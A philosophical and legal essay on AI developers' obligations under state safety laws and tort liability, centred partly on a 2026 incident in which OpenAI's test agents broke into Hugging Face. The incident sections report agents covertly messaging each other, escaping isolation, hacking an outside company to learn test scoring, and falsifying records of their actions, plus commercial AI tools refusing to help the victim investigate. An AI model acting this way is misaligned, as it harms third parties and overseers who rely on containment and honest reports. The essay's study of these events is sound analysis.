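Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts with people who need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. He argues that majority voting respects them because it counts every view and gives each as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. A coin toss would also treat people equally, but it would ignore their views.

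Waldron draws on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. May showed that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every set of votes, treat all voters alike, and favour neither option in advance. Also, if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option must win. The theorem concerns a simple vote, while a real legislature has districts and committees, and a governor can veto its bills. Waldron's argument depends on the legislature coming reasonably close to giving people an equal say.

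In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that it is wrong to lose a vote and then disobey the result, because doing so puts one's own judgement above everyone else's. Each person's judgement about what is fair is fallible and tends to favour people in her own position. If one person's judgement prevails because she is rich or stubborn, everyone else can see that their interests count for less. An equal vote treats people as equals, and even the losers can see that it does. Christiano limits the argument to decisions that respect this equality, so it does not apply to a law that takes away some people's vote or basic liberties.

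SB 53 stays well within those limits. It requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but a company that thinks there is little or no such risk can say so in its framework and give its reasons. xAI would say that forced disclosure violates a basic liberty, and that complaint would be serious if a state made a company profess opinions it rejects.

### When the company thinks the risk is tiny

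A developer may reply that voting is a poor way to settle a question of fact. Christiano partly agrees, and in his work on expertise he proposes that citizens choose society's aims and leave much of the choice of means to specialists. How likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster is mostly a technical question, but engineers have no special standing on the political question of how much people should spend to avoid a small chance of disaster.

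Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model will cause $1 billion in damage, while state officials put the chance at 1 in 1,000. The expected damage is $10,000 a year on the company's estimate and $1 million on the state's. If following the law costs $200,000 a year and would prevent the damage entirely, then solely because of their different risk estimates, the company would calculate that the law costs 20 times its expected benefit, and the state that it costs one fifth.

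Waiting will not soon show who was right. Even if the officials' estimate is correct, there is a 99% chance of ten years without a disaster, so a company's clean record would be weak evidence that the company was right. Someone has to decide before the evidence is in, and the company has a financial interest in the decision.

A disclosure law is also easier to defend to a sceptical company than a ban. SB 53 leaves the company free to release its model, and the published reports give outsiders some of the information they would need to judge whether its confidence is justified. If California had instead restricted releases based on the officials' estimate, an error in that estimate would have harmed the company far more than unnecessary paperwork.

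### Companies that lobby but cannot vote

The equality in Christiano's argument is between people, so denying a company a vote doesn't violate it. The company's owners and staff can vote where they live, and giving the company a vote too would count some of them twice.

In practice, companies have much more influence than most voters. Few Californians could have got a meeting about SB 53, let alone an amendment. Christiano himself argued in 2010 that business owners can undermine democratic equality by using their control of investment against a legislature's aims. Residents who wanted a stronger law therefore have the best complaint about how SB 53 came about. A large developer that helped weaken the bill can't use the unfair process as an excuse for ignoring the law that resulted. A small developer without lobbyists might have a better excuse if the incumbents shaped the rules to suit themselves.

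Lobbying over a safety law might even strengthen a company's duty to obey it. Peter Singer argued in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that people who take part in a vote lead others to expect that they will accept the result, and that this binds them much as consent would. I don't think this argument clearly applies to a company that opposed a bill throughout, since it may have lobbied only to protect itself. The argument is more convincing if the company asked for a particular change, got it, and let legislators believe that it found the amended bill acceptable.

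Someone who accepts the democratic argument can still try to repeal the law, and a company can sue over it as long as it complies in the meantime. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*, a statement from a group that opposes xAI in the case, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are complying with AB 2013. Waldron would be less comfortable with the suit than most lawyers. He is a well-known critic of letting judges strike down statutes, because it allows a few judges, who also decide by majority vote, to overrule representatives elected by millions. Still, American law lets companies sue, and doing so openly is very different from quietly failing to publish what the law requires.

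### Companies in other states

California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million people, a little over a fifth of the US population. A developer in Texas may have no employees who can vote in those states. Adam Thierer told Congress, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues on constitutional grounds that the California and New York bills would impose costs far beyond those states, and that Congress's failure to act does not entitle the states to fill the gap.

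xAI raised the same point against Colorado. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) explains that the company has no office there and accused the state of regulating work done entirely elsewhere. Courts do limit how far a state may burden trade between states, but the limit is looser than it sounds. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

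The moral complaint is stronger. Christiano thinks people owe each other an equal say when their basic interests are closely linked. For advanced AI, that group is at least the whole country, since a model released in Texas is as dangerous in Chicago as in Dallas. His argument therefore supports a decision by Congress better than one by California. It also implies that California should accept a weaker national standard if a fairly elected Congress set one and overrode the states.

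Congress hasn't done that, and the Senate's 99–1 vote was a national decision to leave the states free to act for now, not a vote for any particular state law. Until Congress acts, a Texan developer that sells in California has two better reasons to comply than the Senate vote, and neither depends on the developer having had a vote itself. It entered the Californian market knowing the terms, much as Meta does when it releases a model in Europe under the EU AI Act, and its models might harm Californians.

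### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) starts from the idea that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do, not from voting. An authority normally has authority over someone if she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. She should then treat a directive as replacing the reasons it was meant to take into account, rather than weigh it alongside them. Raz compares this to arbitration, which would be pointless if both sides went back to arguing the original question after the arbitrator's decision.

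A developer's reasons include moral ones, such as not endangering strangers. If only its profits counted, hardly any safety law would pass Raz's test.

On Raz's view, the same law can bind one person and not another, depending on what each of them knows. His example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A leading AI laboratory will be tempted to see itself as the pharmacologist. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. If California told a laboratory exactly how to train its models, the laboratory might well do better by ignoring the instructions.

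A laboratory that knows more about its models does not always make better decisions about them. Suppose ten of its next hundred models are too dangerous to release. Its engineers would spot nine of them, and a crude state rule would catch seven. But the managers, afraid of losing customers to a competitor, overrule the engineers on four of the nine, so the laboratory stops only five. If neither the laboratory nor the rule ever stops a safe model, the laboratory would do better by obeying the rule, even though its engineers know more than the person who wrote it.

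It would do better still under a rule that made managers follow the engineers' warnings, because it would then stop all nine. The three state laws are closer to this kind of rule than to the crude one, because a developer writes its own framework and the state holds the developer to it. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both assumptions fit this arrangement. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have addressed the lack of expertise by instead having the state approve private bodies to certify developers. That helps only if the certifiers don't compete for customers by being lenient.

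Raz's test also favours the state when each developer would spend another month on testing only if its competitors did too. A regulator can set a common deadline without knowing more about models than the developers do. A single state can do this only for developers subject to its law.

Raz's theory has a well-known weakness, which recalls Simmons's institute for philosophers. If a private institute employed the best evaluators in the world, every laboratory might do better by following its advice, but the institute still couldn't order them to delay their models. Stephen Darwall makes the general objection that being a good guide doesn't give someone the standing to make demands. Dagger (2018), in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, draws a related distinction between being an authority on a subject and being in authority over people. Engineers may be authorities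 on a model without being in authority over the people it endangers. Raz could answer that political authority also requires the power to get people to follow a common rule, which the institute lacks. This answer helps with coordination, but it doesn't explain why an elected legislature should have a better claim to authority than a competent dictator.

A laboratory is the exception only if it really does act better on its own, and it would be judging this with the same bias that made the rule necessary.

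### A report the company thinks is useless

Suppose a large developer in California spends 300 staff hours each quarter summarizing the risks of using its models internally. Its safety team is sure the report is useless. The team has never received a question about one and suspects that nobody reads them. SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, so the company could ask to report twice a year, but it wants to stop reporting altogether.

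Waldron and Christiano would tell a company that opposes the law to file the required summary and argue for repeal. The legislators may have made a mistake, but a company that follows only the rules it agrees with gives their decision no weight. Resubmitting last quarter's text with a new date would be no better than not filing, because the company would still be deciding the matter for itself while appearing to comply.

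Raz would ask whether the company can judge if its report is pointless. The company knows what it learns from writing its own summary, but it can't see its competitors' summaries. If three companies each report that a model has become slightly better at avoiding supervision, officials may notice a trend that looked like noise to each company. In that case, the company should file even though its own report seems pointless. If officials don't open the summaries, the case for obeying is much weaker.

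Some mistakes are obvious without reopening the whole question. Raz gives the example of adding up a long column of figures. The total may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again. But if exactly one figure has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total must be wrong, even if only slightly. He thinks it may be reasonable to treat clear mistakes as not binding while still following an authority that makes large but hidden ones. A form that demanded test results for a model the company had deleted would be a clear mistake, but a suspicion that nobody reads the summaries would not establish one.

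The other theories give different answers, mostly depending on whether anyone uses the summaries.

| Theory | If officials compare the summaries | If nobody reads them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic authority | File | File, and campaign for repeal |
| Raz's account | File | Probably no duty to file |
| Tacit consent | File, if the company entered the market on these terms | The same |
| Fair play | File, if competitors do and the company benefits | No duty, since nobody benefits |
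| Natural duty to support just institutions | File | File, while the burden is moderate |
| Simmons's philosophical anarchism | File if silence would endanger or mislead people | No duty |

Without the law, the company's only duty would be to warn people of any immediate danger it found, and it would not have to send the summaries.

California can fairly fine the company for not filing, even if the company is excused under one of the theories in the table. Officials can't run a filing system in which each developer decides whether its own report is worth reading, and 300 hours a quarter is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The fine may also be small for such a company, which might decide to pay it each time instead of filing. On the democratic view, the company would still have done wrong, because the legislature required a report and did not make paying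 a fine of up to $1 million an alternative to filing one.

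## The Hugging Face break-in and liability for dangerous activities

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test. People who damage someone else's property ordinarily have to answer for it, whatever rules they have accepted, so anything OpenAI owes Hugging Face need not depend on a pledge, a decision to enter a market or a vote in a legislature. It is harder to say what a developer owes if it caused damage despite taking reasonable care.

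### The test and the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested how well its newest models could hack by setting agents a series of very difficult exercises in an isolated environment. It left off some of the safeguards that its public products have, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face.

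METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from two AI research groups, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the exercises would be scored. They expected a check on how they found their answers, but OpenAI's version of the exercises had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

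Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to help investigate because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. The company instead used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai to review more than 17,000 actions.

### What OpenAI did next

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that the break-in was connected to its tests, told Hugging Face, and informed the public a day later.

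In that first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that it was investigating the attack with Hugging Face and had given the company access to models that could improve its defences. Neither this account nor the longer one in August mentions paying Hugging Face for the cost of the clean-up. According to Jacobs, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people building cybersecurity tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack, but the deal fell through. The investment would not have been compensation, because OpenAI would have received a share of the company in return.

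OpenAI published a good deal about the incident. It presented this as voluntary, writing in its technical report that it "believes it is important to share learnings with the wider community". METR's investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and that its report discloses any important removals. It also admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Air-accident investigators don't have this worry because they don't need the airline's invitation.

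OpenAI also shut down the model most responsible for the attack, paused one kind of training on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Nobody had ordered it to do this, and it emphasised the cost in its August account.

OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred", which goes further than regretting an accident. But it also said its models' behaviour fell short of "where we want to be", which judges that behaviour by OpenAI's own aims rather than by anything Hugging Face could demand. The difference matters because OpenAI could stop voluntary repairs and disclosures when they became inconvenient, but would need Hugging Face's agreement to stop any that it owed to Hugging Face.

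Two lawsuits have followed, neither brought by Hugging Face. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops its models. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

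California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants safeguards, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, though the court might count them differently. No court has yet ruled on either suit.

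### Repairing a wrong

Aristotle gave the classic account of what a wrongdoer owes in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. When one person injures another, he says, a judge should consider only the injury, not which of them is the better person, and try to restore the equality between them. The wrongdoer owes this duty to the person injured, so a generous donation to cybersecurity research would not settle a debt to Hugging Face unless Hugging Face agreed to it. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed reparation for previous wrongful acts among our basic duties, alongside keeping promises.

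Hugging Face can waive its own claim, and Delangue seemed more interested in helping the field than in getting money back. But OpenAI says its agents also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and Hugging Face can't waive any claims the owners of those accounts may have.

If OpenAI was careless, Ross's duty applies to it directly. There is considerable evidence that it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting online in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking exercises but decided they did not need to stop them. After a second alert on 5 July, the company repaired the system, then resumed the tests on 7 July. It was not running the monitors it used elsewhere to read its agents' reasoning. OpenAI calculates that these would have alerted its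 security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its summary and its technical report on the same day. In the summary, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". Only "should have" comes near to admitting fault, because almost any accident could have been prevented somehow. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If that is true, the problem was easier to foresee.

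Suppose, though, that OpenAI had run every monitor and followed up every alert, and the agents had still got out. Hugging Face would have lost just as much, but Ross's duty might not have applied, because it depends on a wrongful act and there might not have been one.

### The mill owner's reservoir

An English court faced a case like this in the 1860s. John Rylands, who owned a mill in Lancashire, hired competent engineers and contractors to build a reservoir to supply it. They found old mine shafts filled with earth and failed to seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. Rylands had not known about the shafts, and he was not legally responsible for his independent contractors' carelessness.

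Fletcher won anyway. Justice Colin Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who brings something onto his land for his own purposes must keep it in "at his peril" if its escape is likely to do harm. The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), although Lord Cairns confined it to "non-natural" uses of land. The case is the best-known source of strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm even when one has taken reasonable care.

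Blackburn explained that someone hurt in a traffic accident usually needs to prove carelessness because people who go on the road accept some risk from traffic. Fletcher did not need to prove it because he had not accepted the risk of whatever his neighbour might choose to do, and he had no control over it. Blackburn was therefore concerned with whether the victim had agreed to the danger, while arguments about a developer's consent concern whether the company agreed to a rule. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test it didn't know about.

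Hacking agents fit Blackburn's description rather well, since OpenAI assembled them for its own purposes and they were likely to do harm if they got out. They searched for an exit, which water doesn't do, so a tiger might be a better comparison. The keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, however strong its cage was, and can't escape liability by pointing out that he never told it to attack. The same is true of a developer, even though some agents' written reasoning described the break-in as unauthorised. A program has no money and no legal duties, so only the developer can pay.

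*Rylands* would be of little legal use to Hugging Face. English judges have limited it to things that escape from one piece of land and damage another, and since 1994 they have also required that the defendant could have foreseen that type of damage. But Fletcher's moral complaint would have been much the same if the water had ruined something other than a mine.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

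American courts developed the idea into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the standard example. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for a judge to consider. The July test clearly satisfies some of them and barely satisfies others.

| Factor | OpenAI's July test |
| --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Yes, if agents escaped as often as California alleges |
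| The harm is likely to be great | Limited in July, but much greater if agents got into a hospital's systems |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Doubtful, since OpenAI had monitors that it didn't use |
| The activity isn't common | Yes, only a few companies do it |
| It is in an unsuitable place | Hard to apply, because agents can reach any computer that is online |
| Its danger outweighs its value to the community | Disputed, since tests like this show which safeguards a model needs |

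The *Restatement (Third)* reduces the list to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Stolen credentials and copied files are not physical harm, so Hugging Face's claim would probably fail the first condition. Its lawyers would have to argue negligence or rely on laws against unauthorised access to computers.

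The condition about reasonable care creates another difficulty. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car had leaked a poisonous chemical near Chicago, and the railway that had to pay for the clean-up sued the chemical's manufacturer. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. In his view, strict liability was for dangers that remain despite careful precautions, where the best solution may be to do less of the activity or move it elsewhere.

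On Posner's reasoning, the more careless OpenAI was, the less its accident supports strict liability. If monitors would have stopped the agents, the law only needs to require developers to use monitors. Monitors may not stop the next escape, however. METR found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small ways. If future agents become better at this, monitoring will catch fewer of them, and even a careful laboratory will be dangerous.

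### Paying for the dock

Unlike Rylands, who flooded the mine unintentionally, the shipowner's crew in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) damaged someone else's property on purpose, and were right to do so. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in November 1905 when a violent storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore out or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

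The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the storm had thrown a drifting ship against the dock without anyone choosing it, the shipowner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented, partly because they thought someone who rents out dock space accepts the risk of storms.

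The case shows that someone can be justified in doing something and still owe compensation for the harm it causes. OpenAI could argue that someone has to find out what these models can do before criminals use similar ones, and that no test of hacking ability is perfectly safe. Even if OpenAI is right, those arguments only give it a reason to run the test and don't explain why Hugging Face should bear part of the cost.

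OpenAI could reply that the shipowner's crew deliberately used the dock, while nobody at OpenAI decided to use Hugging Face. The break-in saved OpenAI nothing and didn't even improve the agents' scores. This is a fair objection to a close comparison with *Vincent*. But OpenAI deliberately ran a risky test with weaker safeguards to learn something valuable, and part of the risk fell on companies it hadn't asked. Like Rylands, it didn't intend the harm, but it knowingly used a risky means to protect something of its own, as the shipowner did.

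### Risks that run one way

The legal scholar George Fletcher, unrelated to the mine owner, found a common principle in these cases. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that a victim has a right to compensation when the defendant exposed her to a risk greater in degree, and different in kind, from those she imposed in return. Drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, so a driver who is hit has a claim only if the other driver was careless and thereby added to the usual danger. People on the ground impose no comparable risk on aircraft. Fletcher would therefore make an aircraft's owner compensate someone it hits on the ground without proof of carelessness, but would require that proof when two aircraft collide in the air.

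Under this principle, a laboratory's liability may depend on who the victim is. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports the state's allegation that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for health statistics in June. The website's operators don't release hacking agents near OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI exposes them to a risk that they don't impose in return. If the agent had instead broken into the computers of a competitor running similar tests with similar precautions, Fletcher's principle would give the competitor a claim only if OpenAI had been careless.

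Hugging Face is more like the website. It hosts open models that anyone can download, including criminals, so it may make some attacks on OpenAI a little easier. But helping people share software is a much smaller and less direct danger than running thousands of agents that are trying to hack. Hugging Face's own software had flaws, and some of its users had left credentials where anyone could find them. These weaknesses might reduce what OpenAI owes, but they didn't expose OpenAI to any comparable danger.

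Fletcher also allowed excuses, such as unavoidable ignorance. OpenAI says that its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. That excuse is weaker because OpenAI was measuring whether its agents could find unknown flaws, so it should have expected them to find some.

One weakness of the principle is that it depends on how broadly one describes the risks. Any company that runs software online exposes others to some danger, and if all such dangers count as one kind of risk, the risks that OpenAI and Hugging Face impose on each other look more equal. A worse problem is that two laboratories could make their risks reciprocal by both being reckless, so that neither would owe the other anything for an ordinary escape. This may be tolerable between the laboratories, but it does not excuse them from liability to outsiders.

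### Care and the amount of testing

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Strict liability gives a company the same incentive to take such precautions, because each one costs less than the damages the company can expect to avoid by taking it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules differ mainly in how much of a dangerous activity they lead companies to undertake.

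Suppose a test is worth $1 million to a laboratory. Even with every reasonable precaution, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1.2 billion of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $1.2 million. Under negligence, the careful laboratory owes nothing, so it runs the test even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1.2 million, so it cancels the test.

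Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks training and releasing advanced models should count as abnormally dangerous because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. In negligence cases, courts tend to focus on whether the developer skipped a familiar precaution, and rarely consider whether the developer should have built or run the model at all. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, which knows most about the model, and makes it pay if it decides badly.

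Others prefer to keep liability based on fault. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), argues that negligence directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems and to what they did. This is an important advantage, because a court that asked why OpenAI's staff let the exercises continue on 27 June might produce a standard that every laboratory could follow. A court applying strict liability might never need to ask. Negligence also gives a careful company some reward, since it wins its case.

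Strict liability can also discourage useful work. If the test in the example also gives the public $500,000 worth of safety information, its total value is $1.5 million and the laboratory should run it. But the laboratory will cancel the test, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. A government could solve this by paying for the information, but it would have to know which tests were worth paying for.

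Whether strict liability or negligence is the better rule seems to depend on what the developer is doing. Strict liability suits a laboratory's tests of hacking agents well, because the laboratory controls almost all the precautions and outsiders don't even know there is anything to guard against. After a release, customers may misuse the model, change it or connect it to something dangerous, and it is less obvious that the developer should pay for the harm they cause. Negligence is probably the better rule for many of those cases, except where the danger comes from the model itself and no customer could have prevented it.

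The choice between these rules affects whether a developer's duty to pay depends on a legal rule. Even without liability law, a careless developer would have a moral duty to repair the harm it caused, and on Fletcher's principle a careful one often would too. But morality doesn't determine how to value a week of lost work or how long a victim has to bring a claim. Once a fair court or legislature has settled such matters, the developer should accept the answer even if it would have preferred another. Enforcement doesn't require the developer's consent in either case, because if nobody can make the developer pay, the loss stays with a victim who didn't consent to anything.

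### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Ordinary damages cover only the harm that occurred. Weil's more unusual proposal concerns disasters so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them. He wants courts to add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident, so that it pays in advance for the risk it took of causing such a disaster.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion, and the company could pay for almost none of the damage. The project also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $50 million. If courts add $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company expects to pay $1 billion on top of ordinary damages, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. Weil would allow this even when the company had not been malicious or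 reckless, although American law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The largest awards would be for accidents that came closest to causing such a disaster.

The Hugging Face break-in looks much like the smaller accident in this scheme. The known damage was modest, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause incidents in which people lose control of them. But a court would have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster with little evidence. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the extra payment would be $5 billion by the first estimate and $500 million by the second.

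US law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and in the example they are 100 times as large. Four years later it held that a jury may not use them to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil's punitive award would reflect danger to nearly everyone outside the case, so a legislature might do better to impose it as a charge and put the money in a public fund. Aristotle's judge would give the victim the $50 million she lost, but the rest is closer to a tax on danger, and she has no special claim to it.

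### Victims whom money can't reach

A victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, but OpenAI's call on 20 July led the two companies to compare evidence. A less candid developer might have kept quiet. Liability can give developers more reason to do so, because whatever a company publishes about an accident may help the people suing it. California's case, for example, draws partly on what OpenAI reported. State laws that require developers to report serious incidents help, since a company then can't protect itself simply by saying nothing.

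The developer also has to be able to pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $20 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $100 million a year would save the public ten times that amount on average, but it would cost the company five times its expected loss. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants, whose operators must also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. But no insurer can cover a trillion dollars, and the nuclear law limits what operators owe.

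Even a company that can afford damages pays them only after the harm is done. Money can replace a server, fund a week of investigation or support the family of someone who dies, but it can't compensate the person who died. The worst accidents that AI researchers worry about would leave no family to support and no court to award damages. Weil's extra damages could deter developers from risking such an accident only if a smaller one came first and a court recognised that it had nearly been a catastrophe. A person who might die in the larger accident therefore has reason to want the developer stopped before it happens.

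## The 2026 lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued the leading AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want the court to freeze frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems at any given time, before an accident happens. The companies never promised these groups anything, and most of the people the groups want to protect have not yet been harmed. If the companies owe those people anything, it must be because of the risk of harm.

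### The complaint and the freeze

The nonprofits sued in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits invoke three California public policies: developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. A nuisance usually already bothers the neighbours, as smoke does, but the plaintiffs argue that the companies' potential for future harm also counts as one, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

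The order the plaintiffs want would forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its own best current model. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that AI systems could no longer carry out or direct research into more capable ones by themselves. Companies could keep selling existing products. Because each company would be held to its own current level, a company that was behind could not build a model as capable as one its competitor already sells.

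Much of the evidence of danger comes from AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The plaintiffs also list actions AI agents have taken without instructions, such as sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

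These quotations vary in strength. Sam Altman's remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015. Amodei's figure is about AI's future in general and is little guide to the risk from Anthropic's next model. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged only "many important concerns". Together, the quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of a serious danger, but they don't show how dangerous any particular model is.

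Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A San Francisco resident whose only complaint is that an AI might kill her could not have brought this case, because she has not lost money or property.

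Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that by 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. No court seems to have ruled since.

### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September he made a milder request than a halt, asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. A group of eight states sued OpenAI in October and want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

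Responding to Florida, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. He also said that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". It is reasonable to ask a legislature for industry-wide rules, but this is a poor answer to the charge of endangering people, because a failure to act against other companies would not excuse OpenAI's own conduct.

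### Wrongs without victims

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she sleeps through it. Nearly everyone would say he wronged her, though she is no worse off.

Some philosophers explain this by treating risk as a kind of harm. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk makes her worse off even if nothing happens. That seems hard to apply to the sleeper, who never learns of the risk. A simpler explanation is that people need to know what they may do before they know how it will turn out. If the man's only duty was not to kill her, he could only find out whether he had kept it by pulling the trigger. The duty not to kill therefore has to include a duty not to take serious chances with other people's lives. He has that duty even if he never agreed to it and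 no law forbids the act.

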